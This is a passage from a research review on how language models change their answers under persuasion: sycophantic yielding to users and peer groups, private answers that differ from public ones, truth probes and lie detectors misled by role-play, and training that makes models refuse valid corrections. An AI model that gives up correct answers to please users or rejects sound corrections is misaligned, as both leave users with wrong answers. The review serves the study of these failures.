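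Social psychologists distinguish compliance, which is agreeing in public without changing one's mind, from acceptance, in which the private view changes too. Taking the notice as evidence is the clearest case of acceptance, but the explanations overlap because a speaker's word can itself be evidence. Wang and Koch treat yielding and resisting as results of the same belief-updating process, which depends on how far the new view is from the current one, who holds it and how many others press it. A model that shifts its answer toward a knowledgeable user's view may be reasoning well, but deference is a problem when the model shifts just as far for a user who is probably wrong.

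### When a user objects

Early studies of sycophancy measured whether models gave in, but did not establish why. According to Kim and Khashabi's *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), Laban and colleagues (2024) challenged models' answers without giving a reason, for example by asking "are you sure?", and overall accuracy always fell. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that models changed their responses on various tasks to match what the user seemed to expect.

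Kim and Khashabi noticed that developers nonetheless rely on the same models to grade and compare answers, apparently with success. To find out why, they took 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice sets, covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects, and had eight models answer with written reasoning. For each model, they chose questions that another model had answered differently and used the other model's answer as the challenge. The model under test was right in roughly half of these pairs, and the challenge was right in the rest.

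The model then received the challenge either as a user's reply to its own answer or in a judging task, where a single prompt contained the question, both answers and an instruction to choose the more accurate one. The table shows averages over the eight models.

| How the challenge appeared | Right answers given up for a wrong one | Wrong answers given up for the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% |
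| Impersonal reply with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Impersonal reply with the answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |

Seven of the eight models adopted the fully reasoned challenge more often in conversation than as judges, while GPT-4o-mini adopted it more often as a judge. Llama 3.3 70B gave up 80% of its right answers in conversation and 43% as a judge. GPT-4.1 gave up 24% in conversation and 13% as a judge.

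Conversation mainly made the models more willing to switch, whether or not the switch was justified. The gap between the rates of justified and unjustified switches was about 25 percentage points when they judged and 21 when they conversed, so they were almost as good in conversation at telling a sound challenge from an unsound one.

It is less clear that deference caused this. The user who supplies the full reasoning only asks the model to assess it and never claims to agree with it, so the model has no user opinion to defer to. The outcome could also be affected by the challenge coming last in the conversation, or by the model's own answer being in an earlier turn.

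The two replies without reasons are better evidence. An impersonal reply containing only the rival answer led the model to abandon 16% of its right answers, while "The answer should be C" led it to abandon 76%. Both replies gave the same answer without support, so a model weighing evidence should have treated them much alike. But the gap may have other causes. A model can read "The answer should be C" as an instruction to answer C, and the impersonal reply also reminded the model to consider its earlier analysis.

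Adding full reasoning to the impersonal reply did make the models switch more often. It raised justified switches by 35 points and unjustified ones by 29, so wrong reasoning was nearly as effective as right reasoning. Kim and Khashabi also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score the reasoning on both sides of 319 disagreements on a 25-point scale. On average, successful challenges scored 0.9 points higher than the model's original reasoning, and unsuccessful ones scored 2.6 points lower. The models were therefore somewhat sensitive to the quality of the reasoning, as the evidence explanation requires.

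Models newer than those in the early studies vary too much for a single conclusion. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I think the answer is C", GPT-4.1 adopted the user's answer 22% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B did so 94% of the time. These models seldom apologised, unlike the older ones Laban and colleagues tested. They changed or dropped their original reasoning to fit the user's answer, which makes a concession look more like a considered change of mind. Sokol and colleagues found that appeals to friendship no longer work on every model.

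### Judging as a participant and as an observer

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, varied the model's role while keeping the argument the same. They used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. They drew 3,016 pairs of replies from 2,262 posts, each pair containing one marked reply and one unmarked reply. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3, judged every reply twice, once as a participant who played the poster and said whether the reply had changed "their" view, and once as an observer who predicted whether it would change the poster's.

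All eight models were more resistant as observers. The change was most striking in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Its error rates imply that it called about 80% of the replies persuasive as a participant and about 20% as an observer, when the true share was 50%. Observing made it harder to persuade but no more accurate, since it was wrong 46% of the time as a participant and 47% as an observer.

Chen, Chen and Li interpret this as sycophancy, which earlier research traced to training on human preferences. The participant receives the argument in the user's message and tends to concede, whereas the observer is under no such pressure. People show the opposite pattern, usually thinking that others are more easily influenced than they are themselves.

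The result is equally consistent with role-play, because the participant plays someone who has asked strangers to change their mind. The model also answers a different question under each prompt. An observer who expects most replies to fail can reasonably predict failure even when the argument is good. The model doesn't give its own view of the issue in either role. The experiment is therefore good evidence that framing affects judgments of persuasion, but only indirect evidence about whether a model that changes its own answer has been persuaded.

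### Asking in private

If a model agrees only to please whoever is present, it should give its original answer when nobody else can see the reply. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Believed but Not Said* by having ten copies of a model discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. In some runs, one or three of the copies were told to keep asserting the same false answer. After every round, the researchers asked each of the other copies for its answer in a separate call, and kept the reply out of the discussion.

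With three such attackers, the private answers were false in 51.6% of turns, but only 19.7% of the public messages endorsed the false answer. If the models had only been complying publicly, they would have agreed with the false answer more in the discussion than in private. Instead, they agreed more in private, often giving an answer that they had hedged on or ignored in the discussion. Without attackers, only 0.6% of the copies ended up with the false answer, so ordinary variation can't explain the result.

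The private question asked for an answer based on the model's knowledge and the discussion, which could have invited a summary of what the group had said. The researchers therefore repeated the final check with other wordings:

| What the private question asked for | False answers |
|---|---|
| An answer based on knowledge and the discussion | 58.8% |
| The model's own answer | 53.1% |
| The model's own answer, with its earlier messages anonymised | 53.9% |
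| What the group had concluded | 61.5% |

Models kept 86% of their false answers when asked for their own view. In about 14% of cases, a model gave the false answer as the group's conclusion and the true one as its own, so models could distinguish the two questions. This is fairly strong evidence that the false answers reflected more than politeness or a report of the discussion.

It contrasts sharply with Jeripity Venkata's experiment, where GPT-5.5 rarely followed a false sentence once the prompt asked for the model's own knowledge. That prompt also warned that the document might contain errors, and the model had read one sentence instead of a long discussion with several apparent witnesses. The results may also depend on the model. Asking for the model's own answer reduced the share of false answers from 70% to 55% in Google's Gemma 4, but only from 74% to 71% in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.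 Going along with the task may therefore explain many of Gemma's false answers but few of GPT-OSS's.

### Why the usual remedies leave the text in place

In this experiment, the other copies could not see the model's private answers, but the model still had the last five rounds of discussion in its context when it answered. The model also still has the earlier conversation in its context during the unrecorded belief check in Farm, although that check may reduce the pressure to please the user.

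Even when researchers measure actions, as Geng and colleagues did, the model chooses them with the text still in its context, and all four explanations can predict the same choice. For example, a model that is only playing a vegan would also book the vegan restaurant.

An instruction to ignore the text adds more text. If c is the persuasive passage and i is the instruction, the experimenter measures

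p(y | x, c, i)

and hopes that it equals p(y | x, ∅), the probability without the passage. Nothing guarantees this, because the model still processes every word of c. GPT-5.2 couldn't fully set a plausible passage aside when Sun and colleagues told it to use only its own knowledge. The instruction can also overcorrect. A model that had accepted a passage for good reasons might reject it because the prompt casts doubt on it, so a return to the original answer doesn't prove that the model was never persuaded.

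Deleting the passage doesn't show whether the model was persuaded either. A person who changes their mind after reading a pamphlet can keep the new opinion after throwing the pamphlet away, but a model in a fresh session without the passage goes back to its original answers whether it had accepted the argument or merely complied. Experimenters can therefore study the change only while the text is in context, where they can't rule out compliance.

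*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) describes a way to train models to accept good corrections and resist misinformation. It acknowledges that without access to an agent's belief state, researchers can't know whether the agent has changed its belief or is "paying lip service". Several groups have tried to get closer to that belief state by looking inside the model.

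### How a truth probe works

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called its activations. A truth probe is a small classifier that tries to predict from these numbers whether a statement is true. Researchers typically build and use one as follows:

1. They give the model many simple statements that they know to be true or false, such as which country a city is in, and record the activations at the end of each statement.
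2. They fit a classifier, often with logistic regression, which computes P(true) = σ(w · h + b). Here h is the list of activations, w holds a learned weight for each number in it, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a value between 0 and 1.
3. They check the classifier on statements it has not seen.
4. They apply it to the statement of interest with and without the persuasive text in the context, and compare the readings.

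The weights w define a direction in activation space, which researchers call a truth direction or belief direction. These probes can separate simple true and false statements very well. However, they may be detecting something that usually accompanies truth in the training examples, such as how likely a sentence is or how many people believe it.

### Readings that depend on context

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how the sentences before a statement affect a probe's reading of it. They put premises in front of possible answers to school science questions. For example, the premises might say that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there, and the answer might say that New York's shortest day falls in June. In Llama 2 7B, one probe's average reading of the answers was 0.50 with no premises, 0.92 after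 supporting premises and 0.10 after contradicting premises.

A measure of belief should respond to evidence in this way, but the readings also responded to text that gave no evidence. For probes trained on statements without premises, an unrelated premise or a string of random characters moved the reading about 0.7 to 1.2 times as much as the relevant premise did. Training with premises reduced this ratio to roughly 0.4 to 0.7. A shift after a persuasive passage therefore needs to be compared with the shift after an irrelevant one.

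The researchers also asked whether a reading depends on what the context asserts or on the model's own assessment of the premise. They labelled the same premises "incorrect" instead of "correct", which should have made no difference if the model relied on its own assessment. But on the science questions, the average reading for supported answers fell sharply, from 0.92 to 0.60, with the probe just described. In another model, OLMo 7B, the version trained to follow instructions leaned further toward treating assertions as true. A probe reading can therefore change because the model is reasoning from a premise it was given, which is one of the explanations the probe was supposed to rule out. All of these models were small by current standards, with 7 or 13 billion weights.

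A conversation can reverse a probe's readings. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. To keep their probe from simply tracking the expected answer, they fitted it to give correct readings even when the prompt told the model to answer every question with the opposite of the truth. They then replayed a conversation in which an assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The readings stayed about the same for general science questions but reversed for questions on the conversation's topic. Gemma's accuracy on the questions about that topic fell from 78% to 0%.

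Another model had written the assistant's lines, so Gemma's readings could change without Gemma being persuaded. In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the readings switched back and forth depending on which side Gemma was speaking for. This is strong evidence for role-play, because a model weighing the arguments would have had more of them to consider at every turn but no reason to reverse its assessment each time the speaker changed.

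Science fiction stories moved the readings much less. Lampinen and colleagues take this as further support for role-play, since a story doesn't give the model a part to play, as a conversation does. But the evidence explanation predicts the same result, because an openly fictional story is no reason to change one's mind.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found nearly the opposite in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, then applied a probe to its activations on false claims the figure would have accepted, for instance that an ether carries light waves. The model stayed in character, but the probe still mostly classified the claims as false. Training the model further on in-character answers raised the probe's readings by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true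 ones. When challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the models trained this way defended such claims only 14% of the time.

The probe could register larger changes. Training the same model on bad medical advice made it broadly misaligned and raised the readings for some false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. The retrained model defended 56% of the false claims the researchers tested. Role-play can leave the readings nearly unchanged or reverse them, depending on the experiment. The two studies used different models, probes and prompts. One replayed several turns in which the assistant itself made the claims, and the other mostly described a character in advance. Nobody has yet run both kinds of prompt on one model with one probe, so we don't know which difference is responsible.

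### Lie detectors under role-play

Some researchers train probes to detect when a model says something it believes to be false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such probes on models playing characters who deny plain facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Three models answered questions both in character and as an ordinary assistant, producing 8,916 responses. The paper scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

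Six of the eight existing probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 in Llama 3.3 70B when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. In that setup, every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed an assistant prompt, so a probe could score well by detecting which prompt was present. When the researchers placed both answers after the same character prompt, one probe dropped from 0.90 to 0.33 and another from 0.86 to 0.44, which means both ranked the character's false answer above the true one more often than not.

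One follow-up test bears directly on persuasion because it separates truth from compliance with instructions. The prompt is to compute 7 + 6 and answer in square brackets. The probes compare the correct answer in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, with a wrong answer in square brackets. Seven of the eight probes usually ranked the wrong answer higher, with scores from 0.03 to 0.39, so they tracked compliance more than truth. The remaining probe scored 0.96 but got every comparison backwards in another test, where a character privately held a false belief.

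If an experimenter used a probe of this kind to test whether a persuaded model believes its new answer, the probe could indicate belief when the model was only going along with the user.

Better training examples improve probes. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer, so that the compliant answer was false. It scored 0.98 on the characters under a shared prompt and never fell below 0.90 in any of the three models. However, they designed it around the problems they then tested, and other misleading cues probably remain. In Gemma 4, one older probe passed all their tests for such cues but scored only 0.17 on the characters. They used only single-turn conversations, so it is unknown how the new probe would perform after a long argument.

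### Looking for the original premise

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for an unstated step in the model's reasoning instead of using truth probes. They asked four models questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?" The model has to identify Spain first and then Madrid, but "Spain" never appears in the conversation. After the model answered correctly, three scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again.

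At that moment, the researchers looked for Spain with the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that estimates which words a model's intermediate state is likely to lead to later. They measured how often Spain was among the top 100 words and subtracted the figure for an unrelated country. When the model gave in, the difference was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 24 for Gemma-4-E4B, 22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's figure rose to 25 when the researchers hid the model's earlier answer, so the low figure did not mean it had lost the ability to work out the country.

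In the two Qwen models, the premise could still affect the answer. At the most effective strength, pushing the activations toward the original country restored the original answer in 41% and 19% of cases, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated country. The same intervention had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

This suggests compliance but doesn't prove it, because a persuaded model could also represent Spain. The other participants said nothing about where the church is, so a model that had come to accept Rome as the capital of Spain would still represent Spain. A model might also work out the country automatically without using it. Ni and Zou say that their readings don't show what the model believes.

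They also ran a check on low readings, in which a coordinator told the models to report a given answer whatever they believed. The models nearly always complied. Although nobody had tried to persuade them, the difference fell to 25 points in Qwen3.5-4B and to between 0 and 4 in the others. A model that is told what to say may not work out its own answer, so a missing premise does not show that it was persuaded.

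### What a shift in a probe's reading would show

Suppose a truth probe classifies "Melbourne is the capital of Australia" as false before the notice and true afterwards, and an irrelevant notice of the same length has no such effect. This would show that the content of the notice changed how the model processes the claim, not just its final choice of words. But the model may not have accepted the notice as evidence, because a premise, a role or an instruction could produce the same reading.

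To narrow this down, an experimenter could tell the model to play along with the notice and, separately, tell it that the notice is a forgery. A probe that tracks acceptance should stay near "false" in both cases, and should move further from "false" for a well-supported notice than for a bare claim. It should also have passed tests like those of von Klinski and colleagues, in which the compliant answer is wrong. No probe experiment has yet made all these comparisons on the same model.

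An unchanged probe reading doesn't prove that the model is only complying either. The probe may be tracking what the model learned in training while the model bases its answer on something else, or it may work poorly in long conversations. Behaviour can help distinguish acceptance from compliance. Sturgeon and colleagues found that their models were more likely to defend claims with higher probe readings, although the relationship was weak. Acceptance becomes the most plausible explanation if a model defends its new answer when challenged, draws inferences from it and gives it when asked for its own view, and the reading from a well-tested probe also changes. Even then, the acceptance would last only while the notice remained in the model's context.

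## When should a text change a model's answer, and can models learn the difference?

A text should change a model's answer when the evidence it adds outweighs the grounds for the original answer. A low flip rate doesn't show that a model meets this standard, because a model that ignored everything it read would never change its answer. It would also repeat every mistake from its training, even when the user supplied a document that corrected it. Researchers therefore have to measure both how often misleading text makes a model give up right answers and how often sound corrections make it give up wrong ones. The better models can partly tell misleading text from sound corrections, but most attempts to make models resist bad arguments also make them reject good ones.

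### How far should one passage move an answer?

Bayes' rule gives the change in a belief that a piece of evidence justifies. In its odds form, it is

O(H | E) = O(H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Here H is the claim that the model's answer is right, and E is the event that a particular passage appears in the context. O(H) is the odds on H before considering the passage, or the probability that the answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, compares how likely the passage is to appear if the answer is right with how likely it is to appear if the answer is wrong.

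Suppose a model is 95% sure of an answer, which is odds of 19 to 1. It then reads a passage that contradicts the answer and is four times more likely to appear if the answer is wrong than if it is right. The likelihood ratio is 1/4, so the odds fall to 4.75 to 1, a probability of 4.75/5.75, or about 83%. The model should keep its answer but be less confident in it. One passage would justify a switch only if it were more than 19 times more likely to appear if the answer is wrong.

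Two more passages of the same strength would lower the odds to about 0.3 to 1, or 23%, but only if their sources were independent. A user who makes the same assertion three times adds much less evidence, because someone who believes a claim will probably repeat it whether or not it is true. The second message therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the odds stay near 4.75 to 1. Ten websites that copied one press release also count as roughly one source. GPT-4 came close to this standard in the Farm experiment, where repeating a named wrong answer had little effect on it.

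The hard part is estimating the likelihood ratio, which depends on how reliable the source is. On a question with two options, a source that is right 80% of the time gives the ratio in the example (0.8/0.2 = 4), and a model that is 95% sure should switch only for a source that is right more than 95% of the time. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether models take reliability into account. They asked four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, questions the models had already answered correctly, this time with a source that endorsed a wrong option. The models followed the source more often when the prompt gave it a better record on past questions. When the user and a reliable source backed different wrong options, models that switched tended to side with the source. Both results are in the direction Bayes' rule requires,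 but they don't show that the shifts were the right size.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that norms of Bayesian updating don't yet apply to many language models, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a system without perception. That is a fair objection to calling a model irrational, but a developer who wants accurate answers can still ask whether a document changed an answer as much as it should have. Shapira and colleagues use Bayesian updating only as a standard for judging such changes. They add that whether a change is warranted depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the new answer turns out to be right.

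### Misleading and corrective persuasion in one test

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) introduces DuET-PD, a test that measures both kinds of change. It has 1,300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics, and 946 from SALAD-Bench, where one option is a safe response to a risky request. One SALAD-Bench question asks how to open a bank account under a fake identity, and the option marked correct is to see a financial adviser instead. The researchers set aside half of the questions for training and tested nine models on the rest.

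The model first answers each question. If it is right, a simulated user spends three messages arguing for a wrong option, usually one that GPT-4o-mini had picked as most plausible. If it is wrong, the user argues for the right option. The user begins every message by stating what the correct answer "actually" is. In six versions of the test, the user then adds one appeal, to evidence, logic, an expert, an institution, hope or fear. In the seventh, the user only repeats the statement. After each message, the researchers run an unrecorded belief check, as in Farm.

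The table gives flip rates after three messages, averaged over the seven versions.

| Model | Knowledge: right answers given up | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers given up | Safety: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 85.3% | 12.5% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 96.4% | 24.4% | 63.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.8% | 95.2% | 26.6% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% | 97.6% | 75.1% | 65.8% |
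| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Average of all nine | 79.3% | 93.2% | 52.2% | 54.2% |

In the paper's best-known result, GPT-4o had only 27.32% accuracy on knowledge questions under sustained misleading persuasion. By the paper's formula, this is accuracy over all the questions, including those GPT-4o got wrong at the start, although the paper in one place describes it as the share of right answers that GPT-4o kept. GPT-4o's accuracy before persuasion was 55.85%, so it kept about 49% of its right answers.

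On knowledge questions, every model accepted corrections more often than falsehoods. The gap was 34 points for GPT-4o but only 2 for Llama 3.1 8B, which adopted nearly anything the user proposed. Some of the gap may exist because models are probably less sure of their wrong answers, and so more likely to change them regardless of the message.

Tan and colleagues see a trade-off in which more capable models become stubborn, because GPT-4o accepted 85% of corrections while Llama 3.1 8B accepted 99%. But Llama also accepted 97% of the falsehoods, so its 99% is not much of a strength. Qwen2-7B, another small model, accepted slightly fewer corrections than GPT-4o. The evidence that GPT-4o is stubborn is stronger on safety questions, where it corrected only about a quarter of its wrong answers, although it had only about 70 to correct.

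They also report a possible trend toward sycophancy, because newer versions of three open models gave up more right answers on safety questions than their predecessors. The newer Mistral and Qwen models also accepted more corrections, by a similar amount, so they had become easier to sway toward either right or wrong answers. Only the newer Llama model both gave up more right answers and accepted fewer corrections.

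### Equally good arguments on both sides

One knowledge question asks what kind of variables a "functional analysis" in psychology identifies. The right answer is "controlling", and the user's misleading answer is "dependent". The evidence-based appeal for each answer cites a study in the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*. Each answer also has endorsements from the American Psychological Association and a renowned psychologist, Dr. Jane Smith for the right answer and Dr. John Smith for the wrong one. A reader who knew nothing about the subject would have little reason to prefer either answer.

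A model can therefore do well on DuET-PD mainly by comparing the user's claim with what it learned in training. The corrections are true, but they come with no better support than the falsehoods, so by the standard of Shapira and colleagues it isn't clear that a model should treat them differently. This may explain why adding arguments didn't help models tell corrections from falsehoods. Compared with plain repetition, evidence-based appeals made the two OpenAI models accept more corrections (by 7.7 points) and more falsehoods (by 8.7 points). For the seven open models, these appeals were slightly less persuasive than repetition in both directions. A test of whether models can judge arguments would need real evidence behind the corrections and detectable flaws in the misleading messages.

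### Standards that don't need an answer key

Some researchers check whether a model's revision follows from the new information, whether or not that information is true. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced Belief-R, an early test of this kind, in which a model receives premises in sequence and must decide whether an earlier conclusion still holds. In an invented example, a model reads that Ana studies in the library whenever she has an essay due, and that she has one due today. It can conclude that she is in the library. If it then reads that Ana can study there only when the library is open, that conclusion no longer follows. Other added premises don't affect the conclusion, so a model that always revises will make mistakes, as will one that never does.

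*AGM-Bench* applies a stricter set of rules from the logic of belief change to 2,400 artificial scenarios. The seven models it tested nearly always accepted the new information and avoided contradicting themselves. However, they often changed more beliefs than the information required, including unrelated ones. Over several rounds of revision, they also kept information that later premises had withdrawn. Models trained to reason at length did better on a single revision but got worse faster over several rounds.

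These tests use premises that the model should take as given, whereas a persuasive text may be false. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) use probabilities instead. They ask a model to estimate each quantity in Bayes' rule, calculate the belief that follows from those estimates, and compare it with the belief the model states after seeing the evidence. For example, if a model estimates a 95% chance that an answer is right, and a 20% chance of seeing the evidence if the answer is right and 80% if it is wrong, its belief in the answer should fall to 83%. If it states 60%, its error is 23 points.

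They tested six models on how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. Even with no outside opinion in the prompt, the models' stated beliefs were far from what their own estimates implied. The typical error ranged from 20 points for GPT-4o-mini to 45 for Mistral 7B.

Atwell and colleagues then added an opinion and attributed it either to a third party or to the user. This comparison separates a reasonable response to another person's view from extra deference to the user. Attributing the opinion to the user instead of a third party nearly doubled the odds that Llama 3.2 3B gave to the favoured outcome. In GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, it raised the odds by only 7 or 8%, a small effect, although Atwell and colleagues call the results definitive proof that users have an outsized influence.

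Their measure of error has a weakness, because the calculated belief reflects the evidence but not the person's opinion. If that opinion is informative, a rational model should move past the calculated value, and the method would count this as a mistake. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model can apply Bayes' rule perfectly to badly wrong estimates.

### A challenge that contains no evidence

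Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", challenges that contain no information about the question itself. They counted a change as justified if it corrected a mistake and unjustified if it abandoned a right answer. Some models gave up right answers while others kept them, and the models' initial accuracy didn't explain the difference.

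Neither reply gives a model much reason to prefer another answer, but either can give it a reason to check its work. Huang and Zhang found that two Anthropic models differed sharply in this respect. In their arithmetic problems, a model must track two counters through many rounds and decide whether one ends above a threshold. Without an objection, Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15% of its second replies. Under four of the six civil objections, it did so in 70 to 91%, and about nine in ten of those replies reached the right answer. After a fairly confident contrary opinion, it gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points.

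Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without recalculating. When its reply to the same opinion showed no calculations, it changed its answer 98% of the time, and the pressure affected its right answers more than its wrong ones. Sonnet's changes came mostly from new work, even though the user gave no new information. A single flip rate would not distinguish between these two behaviours.

### Does context act like accumulating evidence?

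*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) proposes that models respond to text in the context roughly as Bayes' rule describes. It studies in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Each example adds evidence for one concept over another, but with diminishing returns. In simplified form,

log O(N) = log O(0) + k × N^(1−α)

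where O(N) is the odds on the concept after N examples, k is the strength of the first example, and α sets how quickly returns diminish. With α = 0, every example counts equally. Converting the odds to a probability gives an S-shaped curve, so a model may barely respond to the first few examples and then change its behaviour quickly. Pushing the model's activations toward the concept shifts the curve, so that it needs fewer examples.

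Suppose a rival answer starts with a 5% probability and the first example multiplies its odds by four. The rival becomes more likely than the original answer at the third example if α = 0, and at the fifth if α = 0.5.

The formula fits some of the findings on persuasion. An argument that shifts the log odds by a fixed amount will change an uncertain answer far more often than a firm one, as Huang and Zhang found on moral questions. Huang, Kwak and An found that most changes of answer came after the first or second message, which is also consistent with diminishing returns.

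Other results suggest that it doesn't extend to persuasion in general. In each of two small open models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed to sycophantic answers. The models then gave in to users less often but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. They still learned arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt as well as before, so responding to a claim and learning from examples seem to depend on partly different mechanisms.

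The formula also describes a belief about which pattern the context follows, which can differ from a belief about the world. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, GPT-5.5 nearly always followed a false sentence, but the sentence lost almost all its effect when the prompt asked for the model's own knowledge. An account based on the amount of evidence would have to explain this drop, perhaps by treating the sentence as strong evidence of the answer the task required but weak evidence of the truth. Even a perfect fit would show only how much models change their answers, not whether they change them by the right amount.

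### Training models to resist and to accept

A model that sees only false claims during training, as in Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning, can learn to reject everything. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that training models only to resist persuasion helped them against misleading persuasion but left them unable to accept corrections. Training them only to accept persuasion generally had the opposite effect. Training on both kinds of example gave the best overall accuracy when misleading and corrective cases were equally common, and for Llama models it was best on every measure. With this training, a team of two models also performed well whichever model answered first, which neither one-sided method achieved.

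Tan and colleagues tried a similar approach on Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies so that it favours the better one. In the better replies of their resist-only data, the model politely refutes a false claim. Their balanced version, Holistic DPO, adds examples in which the model's better reply is to thank the user for a correction and adopt it. They also tested prompting the model to weigh evidence carefully.

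| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge: right answers given up | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers given up | Safety: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Cautious prompt | 94.8% | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.3% |
| Resist-only, all data | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Resist-only, a fifth of the data | 72.1% | 92.3% | 13.6% | 64.8% |
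| Balanced, all data | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

The full resist-only training made the model nearly impossible to mislead or correct on safety questions. Balanced training raised its accuracy on these questions under misleading persuasion from 4.2% to 76.5%, and it still accepted about as many corrections as before. Some of that gain came from higher initial accuracy, which rose from 72% to 89%.

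On knowledge questions, the balanced model still switched away from almost three quarters of its right answers. A likely reason for the difference is that the right answer to a safety question is easy to recognise, because it is the refusal to help with something harmful, while the right answer to a physics question has no such simple marker. On safety questions, a model can learn to accept arguments for refusing and reject arguments for the other options without assessing the arguments themselves.

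The fourth row of the table also weakens the case for balanced examples. With only a fifth of the data, resist-only training did slightly better than full balanced training on both knowledge measures. On safety questions, it resisted about equally well but accepted corrections 5.5 points less often. Much of the damage from resist-only training may come from too much training. With balanced examples, the model's ability to accept corrections declined only gradually as the researchers added data, so the balanced examples did protect against this.

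Atwell and colleagues rewarded Llama 3.2 1B for stating beliefs that followed from its own estimates, without labelling claims as true or false. Two versions of this training reduced the model's Bayesian error. In one set of measurements, the first version nearly eliminated the extra influence of the user's opinion but made the model respond much more to the opinions of third parties. The main results don't include a test of whether the trained models still accepted sound corrections.

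### The cost in correctability

Newer work finds that models that resist users' suggestions also tend to resist those from good sources. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted a suggestion from the user and from a source described as reliable, when half of the suggestions were right. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of the reliable source's, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. A test of sycophancy alone would rate Opus far above Sonnet but would not show how rarely Opus accepted suggestions from the reliable source.

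Opus may have been surer of its answers, in which case some of its resistance could be reasonable. But a difference in confidence between models can't explain why prompts meant to reduce sycophancy, which warned only about the user's opinions, also made the same model less willing to follow reliable sources. The drop in sycophancy and the drop in following reliable sources were closely correlated (0.87 among the frontier models). The researchers also searched separately for the 1,000 weights most involved in each behaviour, and about a third were the same. Repeating the sycophancy search with different examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85%, so the two behaviours share some of the weights they depend on, but not all.

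*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a test that separates yielding to unsupported pressure from revising an answer based on real evidence. Methods that made models better at resisting pressure often made them worse at responding to evidence, and vice versa, even when training aimed at both. The researchers tried to separate the two by adjusting only the part of the model's activations specific to unsupported yielding, but the gains were modest and varied between models.

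Group pressure raises the same problem. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared unanimous groups of simulated peers with groups that gave mixed answers. Unanimous wrong peers increased harmful changes much more than unanimous right peers increased helpful ones. This result isn't directly comparable with DuET-PD's, where corrections succeeded more often than falsehoods on knowledge questions. DuET-PD reports how often answers changed, while Qu, Fu and Hu report the increase over a mixed group, which may already have prompted many of the helpful changes. Asking models to reason step by step, or to reflect before revising, didn't reliably prevent the harmful changes while keeping the helpful ones.

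*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tests six methods of reducing conformity on three sets of questions. All six made models more resistant to conforming but less open to correct peers, including an instruction the researchers had written to avoid that trade-off. Models conformed most when they had no independent way to check an answer. Hussain and Nielbo conclude that a system that needs both resistance and openness should give the model a way to check answers rather than another instruction to stand firm. For arithmetic, the model can redo the calculation, as Sonnet 4.6 did. For a date or a medical finding it doesn't know, it would need a source independent of the person making the argument.

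## How could a model's own essay differ from someone else's text?

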